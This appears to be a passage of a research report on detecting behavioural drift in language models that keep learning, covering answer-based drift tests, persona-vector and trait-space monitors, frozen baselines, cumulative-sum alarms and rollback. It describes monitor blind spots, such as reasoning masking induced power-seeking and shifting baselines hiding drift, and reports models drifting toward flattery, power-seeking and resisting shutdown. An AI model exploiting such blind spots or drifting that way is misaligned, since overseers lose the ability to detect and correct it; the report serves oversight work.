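Approval could still have played a part. To find out, someone would have to train two versions of a model over many updates, using users' reactions in only one and keeping everything else in the training the same. They would then have to ask both the same questions about values after each update. Meta's experiment with hearts made the right kind of comparison, but it covered one round of training and mostly measured tone, helpfulness and safety. Outsiders can question a released model, but they can't retrain it without its users' reactions.

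## Monitoring a model that keeps learning

An unchanged model that answers the same questions twice will give some different answers, so a difference between two checkpoints may be only noise. Anyone monitoring a model that keeps learning has to separate this noise from real drift. In October 2026 Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, published a tool for doing this. It compares the answers of two versions, so it works on any model a tester can question.

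### Measuring drift from answers

The instrument uses three sets of questions. Thirty ask whether the model would turn down resources, access or influence that its task doesn't require. Another 30 ask whether it would let its operator stop or modify it. Each of these 60 questions comes in six wordings, so that the result doesn't depend on a single phrase. The last set contains 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. A separate model labels each answer as aligned or not, and

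drift = share of aligned answers from the new version − share from the reference version

Kaplan first ran a null test, in which each model version answered every question twice and he compared the two samples. Across 40 combinations of version and settings, the samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points on the questions about resources. The difference was statistically significant in two of the 40, the number expected by chance. Someone who sampled each version only once could easily report a drift of 3 points in a model that hadn't changed.

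Most of this noise came from the models. When the labelling model scored 600 answers again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and labelling accounted for only 2–16% of the variability in a comparison. Asking more questions therefore improves precision more than finding a better labelling model does. New questions also help more than new wordings, because a model tends to answer different wordings of the same question alike.

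A biased judge can still compare two versions of a model, provided that its bias is the same for both. A developer who updates the model should therefore keep the old judge or rescore the old answers with the new judge. Running both versions on the same server is also safest, because Kaplan's readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

Kaplan states the smallest drift that the instrument would detect 80% of the time, using the usual 5% significance level:

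smallest detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which keeps false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives the 80% chance of detection. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions. With 30 questions, Kaplan could detect a drift of about 3 points in the model Qwen3.5-9B when it reasoned before answering. Answers varied more for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the smallest detectable drift was 6.5 to 11 points. Detecting a 5-point drift in those cases would take 50 to 140 questions.

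When the instrument detects no change, Kaplan reports how large a change it could have missed. In one comparison, the share of aligned answers fell by 4.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant. But the true fall could have been as large as 9.2 points, so the result doesn't establish that the model stayed the same. Rare behaviour is especially hard to track. Distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version of the model.

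### A shift that reasoning kept out of the answers

To check that the instrument detects real drift, Kaplan induced drift by training both models on answers to 6,000 medical questions. He varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful, from none to all. He kept the amount of training the same throughout and trained the reference version only on correct answers. The table shows the drift on the questions about resources. Its last column gives a measure of power-seeking taken inside the model, as a percentage of the shift when all the answers were harmful.

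| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen with reasoning (points) | Qwen without reasoning (points) | Internal reading in Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

At a dose of 75%, a tester who left reasoning on would have found no significant drift and concluded that any real drop was below about 3 points. With reasoning off, the same weights showed a drop of 30 points. Llama, which doesn't reason before answering, dropped by 19 points at that dose.

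A few sentences of reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run at the 75% dose, the drop was about 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning, even though Kaplan usually had to stop the model before it finished reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots also seemed to hide some of the change, but much less.

The model doesn't seem to have planned something harmful and then covered it up, since less than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. Kaplan suggests that the training mainly changed how the model answers directly, because the medical examples contained no reasoning. Reasoning may also let the developer's original safety training influence the answer again. Another part of the explanation is that reasoning made every version more aligned, so differences between them were harder to see.

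Customers often shorten reasoning or switch it off to save time and money. A model could pass its tests with reasoning on and then behave much worse for those customers, so Kaplan recommends testing both ways. If a model learned flattery from short chats without reasoning, that flattery might be hard to see in tests with reasoning on.

An average across many traits can also hide drift. In a preliminary run with seven traits, a fully harmful dose had no detectable effect on the overall score, but the score for declining extra resources fell by about 18 points.

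Kaplan's experiments used two small models, a deliberate change and a single burst of training. They are good evidence that the instrument works, but they don't show how often this kind of drift occurs in products that learn from users.

### Reading traits inside the model

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Some traits correspond to a direction in these numbers. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how researchers find such a direction, which they call a persona vector. For sycophancy, the steps would be:

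1. Give the model instructions that bring out sycophancy, and others that suppress it.
2. Have another model score the answers, and keep those that clearly follow the instructions and make sense.
3. Average the activations over each group of answers.
4. Subtract one average from the other.

persona vector = average activations in sycophantic answers − average activations in the others

A tester can measure how far a later version of the model's activations have moved along the vector for a trait. Researchers also use these vectors to strengthen or weaken a trait and to filter out training data likely to cause it.

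Monitoring many versions of a model requires a direction in its activations that keeps its meaning as the model changes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable vectors for several traits after 0.22% of the first stage of Olmo 3's training. Adding these early vectors to the finished assistant's activations still brought out the traits, but the earliest vectors had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones, where 1 means the same direction. Most of this change in direction came early, so a vector taken from a finished model may last longer, but a developer would still need to check it from time to time.

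Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, track seven traits together: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, openness to correction, sycophancy and confidence. They find the seven directions once, in the starting model. At every checkpoint they run 115 neutral prompts, average the activations and calculate, for each trait,

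change in reading = (checkpoint's average activations − starting model's average activations) · trait direction

The dot product multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, which gives the distance moved along the trait's direction. A statistical model then uses the seven changes to predict how often the checkpoint would give misaligned answers. Nghiem and colleagues call a checkpoint dangerous if it actually gives misaligned answers more than 6% of the time.

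The researchers built the monitor on four sets of training data and tested it on three others, using four open models with seven to nine billion parameters each. It missed four of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged five of 251 safe ones. A monitor based on a single persona vector for "evil" missed eight and wrongly flagged 64.

However, the monitor usually gives no early warning. In four of the 24 training runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the model's answers crossed the 6% line. It did so at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and afterwards in the other four. But the monitor takes little compute, so a developer can run it at every checkpoint and run full behavioural tests only on those it flags.

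Nghiem and colleagues tested their monitoring method only on training from example answers, but models often learn from approval through reinforcement learning. Long but harmless training also moves the method's readings, which is a problem for a model that never stops learning. In one such run, a simple alarm based on the main direction of movement wrongly flagged about 69% of checkpoints. Adjusting for the number of training steps reduced that to under 3% for one model and zero for the other three.

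The monitor also never gave a warning when the starting model was already misaligned, probably because it measures change from that model. A developer who recalibrated it on each new version could therefore miss all the misalignment that had built up before then.

Kaplan used Nghiem and colleagues' code to take the internal readings in his table. The readings rose with the dose of harmful answers in training, as did misalignment in the answers the model gave without reasoning. But training on correct medical advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful answers moved it further, and it did so without making the model's answers any less aligned. An internal reading can show that something has changed, but only a comparison with harmless training shows whether the change is bad.

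These methods require access to a model's weights or activations, which companies seldom give to outsiders. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) tries to detect drift without that access by checking a chatbot's prompts one at a time against reference points that users can write themselves. It therefore looks for drift in use rather than in the weights.

### How far Anthropic relies on internal readings

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, but translating its internal activations into text has gone better. Monitors that Anthropic runs on its products now build on such translation tools, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

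*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of these translation tools, which uses two copies of the model. One learns to describe a set of activations in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activations from the description alone. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the description must have captured a good deal of the information in them. The description can still be misleading, because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and not truthful explanation. Anthropic used the tool to help diagnose safety problems in Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

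Lindsey expects such tools to become more important, because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Tests based only on answers and written reasoning may then detect less. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as "poorly understood", and warns that some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops. For now, a developer has good reason to use both kinds of measurement and to investigate when their results differ, as they did for Qwen.

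### Comparing each version with the first

The choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of test. In the earlier example, users' slight preference for flattery raised it from 10% to 50% of answers in 33 rounds. Suppose the developer measures flattery perfectly and can choose between two release tests. One blocks any version whose flattery rate is more than 2 percentage points above that of the previous checkpoint. The other blocks any version whose rate is more than 5 points above that of the frozen first version.

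| Round | Share of answers with flattery | Rise over previous checkpoint (points) | Rise over first version (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 12.0% | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 13.4% | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 14.2% | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 15.1% | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 29.7% | 1.4 | 19.7 |
| 33 | 50.1% | 1.7 | 40.1 |

The first test never blocks a version, because no round adds more than 1.7 points. The second blocks the version from round 7, although it allows a rise more than twice as large. At Cursor's fastest pace of a new version every five hours, round 7 would come after a day and a half.

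Lowering the limit on the first test wouldn't solve the problem, because real measurements contain noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change at the 5% level, a tester needs about

answers per version = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of flattering answers and 7.84 is the square of 2.8. The first round raises flattery from 10% to 10.62%, and detecting that takes about 38,000 answers from each version. Detecting the accumulated rise from 10% to 15% takes about 680. The difference is so large because the required number grows with the square of the precision: a change one-eighth the size needs roughly 64 times as many answers, or slightly fewer here because flattery varies less when it is rarer.

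These figures assume independent answers. If they come from several wordings of the same questions, the tester may need up to three times as many answers, judging by the correlations Kaplan found.

With only 680 answers per version, the test against the previous checkpoint would still raise alarms, but mostly by chance. It would block about one version in nine even if the model never changed, compared with about one in five in the first round of the flattery example. A developer who investigated these alarms would usually find nothing and might start to ignore them.

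The test against the first version can also miss drift at that sample size. When the true rise is almost exactly 5 points, the measured rise exceeds the limit only about half the time because of noise. But the rise keeps growing, so later versions become easier to catch, whereas a test against the previous checkpoint measures only the latest round's change.

A fixed baseline only helps with traits that someone has chosen to measure. Neither test would have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025, because OpenAI wasn't measuring it before release.

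### Adding up evidence from many versions

Testing only the latest version against the first ignores the results from the versions in between. A cumulative-sum chart includes them by keeping a running total. Hospitals often use these charts to monitor surgeons. In *CUSUM*'s example, a surgeon should succeed in nine procedures out of ten, so each failure adds 0.9 and each success subtracts 0.1. A success, a failure and four more successes give totals of −0.1, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. If the surgeon keeps to the target, the additions and subtractions cancel out in the long run, but if failures become more common, the total climbs.

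For the flattering chatbot, the developer could ask each new version 200 questions and update a score:

new score = old score + measured share of flattery − 11%, or 0 if that is negative

The 11% is one point above the first version's rate, so the score tends to return to zero when the share of flattery varies only through ordinary noise. Flattery shares of 10.6%, 11.3%, 12.0%, 12.7% and 13.4% in the first five rounds would give scores of about 0, 0.3, 1.2, 2.9 and 5.3 points. The developer chooses the score at which it stops releases and investigates.

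| Alarm limit (points) | Round in which rising flattery passes the limit | Average time between false alarms if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | about 10 rounds |
| 5 | 5 | about 50 rounds |
| 10 | 7 | about 500 rounds |

The second column assumes that the measurements match the true shares, and the third is an approximation for 200 independent answers. A lower limit gives a faster signal but more false alarms, a trade-off that *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* also describes for surgery. With a new version every five hours, the lowest limit would interrupt work with a false alarm about every two days, and the highest about every three and a half months. The highest limit still detects the flattery in round 7, using less than a third of the answers per version that a single comparison needs.

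At that speed, testing each version against the last with 38,000 answers would take more than 180,000 answers a day for one trait, while the chart would take about 1,000.

The target has to come from the first version. If the developer recalculated it from recent versions, the target would rise as the flattery increased, and the score might never climb.

A chart based on live conversations also has to adjust for changes in what people ask, just as studies of the Supreme Court do for changes in its cases. Hospitals adjust their charts for how ill their patients are. *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* simulated charts designed to give a false alarm about once in 400 normal cases. In one setting, a chart that didn't adjust for differences between cases gave a false alarm about once in 267 cases, while the adjusted chart stayed very close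 to once in 400.

### Finding out whether approval is responsible

A chart can show that flattery has risen but not why. To find the cause, the developer needs the kind of comparison described earlier, with a second model whose training leaves out only users' approval. Then

effect of approval = flattery in the approval-trained model − flattery in the comparison model

If flattery rises from 10% to 15% of answers in the model that learns from approval, but only to 12% in a comparison model that doesn't, approval accounts for 3 of the 5 points and something else in the training caused the other 2. About 2,000 answers from each model would be enough to detect the difference.

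Kaplan's results show why the comparison model also needs to be trained. Training on correct medical advice lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points in Llama and by 31 points in Qwen without reasoning. If he had compared the models trained on harmful advice only with the originals, he would have blamed that advice for drops in refusals that training on correct advice also caused.

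Chance also affects training, so one pair of models could differ for reasons unrelated to approval. The developer would do better to compare several pairs. The developer must also avoid training the comparison model on answers written by the approval-trained one, or it could learn the flattery from them.

### Keeping the questions up to date

A fixed set of test questions becomes less useful over time, because users begin to ask about new things and the old questions can end up in training data. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and no set of questions can rule this out.

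After the questions are replaced, a change in the score could come from the new questions instead of the model. To separate the two, evaluators can also ask the first version the new questions. Suppose the first version flattered in 10% of its answers to the old questions and flatters in 14% of its answers to the new ones. If the current version flatters in 19% of its answers to the new ones, it has drifted by 5 percentage points, not 9.

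This works only as long as the developer keeps the first version's weights and a way to run them. Otherwise, the developer has to link the sets through a later version that answered both. Each link adds some error, so after many replacements the comparison with the first version becomes much less certain.

It is sensible to replace a few questions at a time and to keep some secret from the people who train the model. Saving all the answers also helps, because a better judge can score them later.

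### Limits on total change, and rollback

A developer can limit how far each trait moves from the first version, as with the 5-point limit in the flattery example. The training penalty doesn't replace this limit, because it restrains the model's overall movement without limiting any particular trait.

Setting separate limits for many traits produces more false alarms. If a developer tests 20 unchanged traits independently at the 5% level, the chance that at least one appears to have changed is 64%. Repeating a failed test with new answers before blocking a release would remove most of these alarms but cause a short delay.

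A limit on total change also stops working if the developer keeps resetting the baseline. If the current version became the new baseline every three rounds, the 5-point test would never block anything, because flattery rises by just under 5 points in its fastest three rounds. The baseline will have to move for traits that are meant to change, but the developer should make that decision openly and record how far the model has moved since the original version, so that a series of reasonable exceptions doesn't add up to drift.

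When a version fails, the developer can restore an earlier one. The previous version is usually good enough after a sudden fault, but not after slow drift. Going back from round 7 to round 6, for example, would only reduce flattery from 15.1% to 14.2%. OpenAI faced a milder form of this problem in April 2025, because the version it restored may also have been too sycophantic.

Going back to the first version would remove all the added flattery, along with seven rounds of improvements. The developer could then repeat the useful training without the feedback that rewarded flattery. If the developer restarted with the same rewards, the model would reach the limit again seven rounds later. The developer may also need to delete the notes stored about users, because restoring old weights doesn't remove them.

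### Who could run these checks

Outsiders can run the tests that need only a model's answers, but the others require the developer's cooperation. The table lists how many answers and training runs each test needs, since these numbers change more slowly than prices.

| Check | Who could run it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's questions | Anyone who can query the model | 790 answers per version, or 1,580 to test with and without reasoning |
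| Comparison with the first version | The developer, or outsiders while that version is available | About 680 answers per version to detect a rise from 10% to 15% |
| Cumulative-sum chart | Anyone who can query every version | About 200 answers per version, and time spent on false alarms |
| Trait-space monitoring | Anyone with access to the model's activations and weights | 12 training runs and 156 tested checkpoints to set up, then 115 prompts per checkpoint |
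| Comparison model | The developer | A second training run for every update |
| Rollback | The developer | Storage for old weights, and lost improvements |

The behavioural tests also need a judge to label every answer, while trait-space monitoring, once set up, needs neither a judge nor written answers, so each reading costs little. Kaplan ran his tests on one rented graphics processor at a time, so a university or a consumer group could afford something similar for a small open model. For a large commercial model, the answers would cost more, and the company might not let outsiders switch reasoning off.

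Outsiders also depend on companies to say when a model has changed and to keep old versions running. If a company withdraws the first version, outsiders can't ask it new questions, but they can still compare later versions' answers with any they saved from it. Anyone outside the company who wants to study slow drift should therefore start collecting answers as soon as a model is released.

A comparison model is probably too expensive to train alongside every release of a large model. A developer could train one for a sample of updates, or use a smaller model that learns from the same feedback, though the feedback might affect the smaller model differently.

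Independent evaluators working inside a company could run all of these checks if the company gave them enough access. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measurements. If they could also keep a frozen copy of each model's first version, they would notice if the company changed the baseline.
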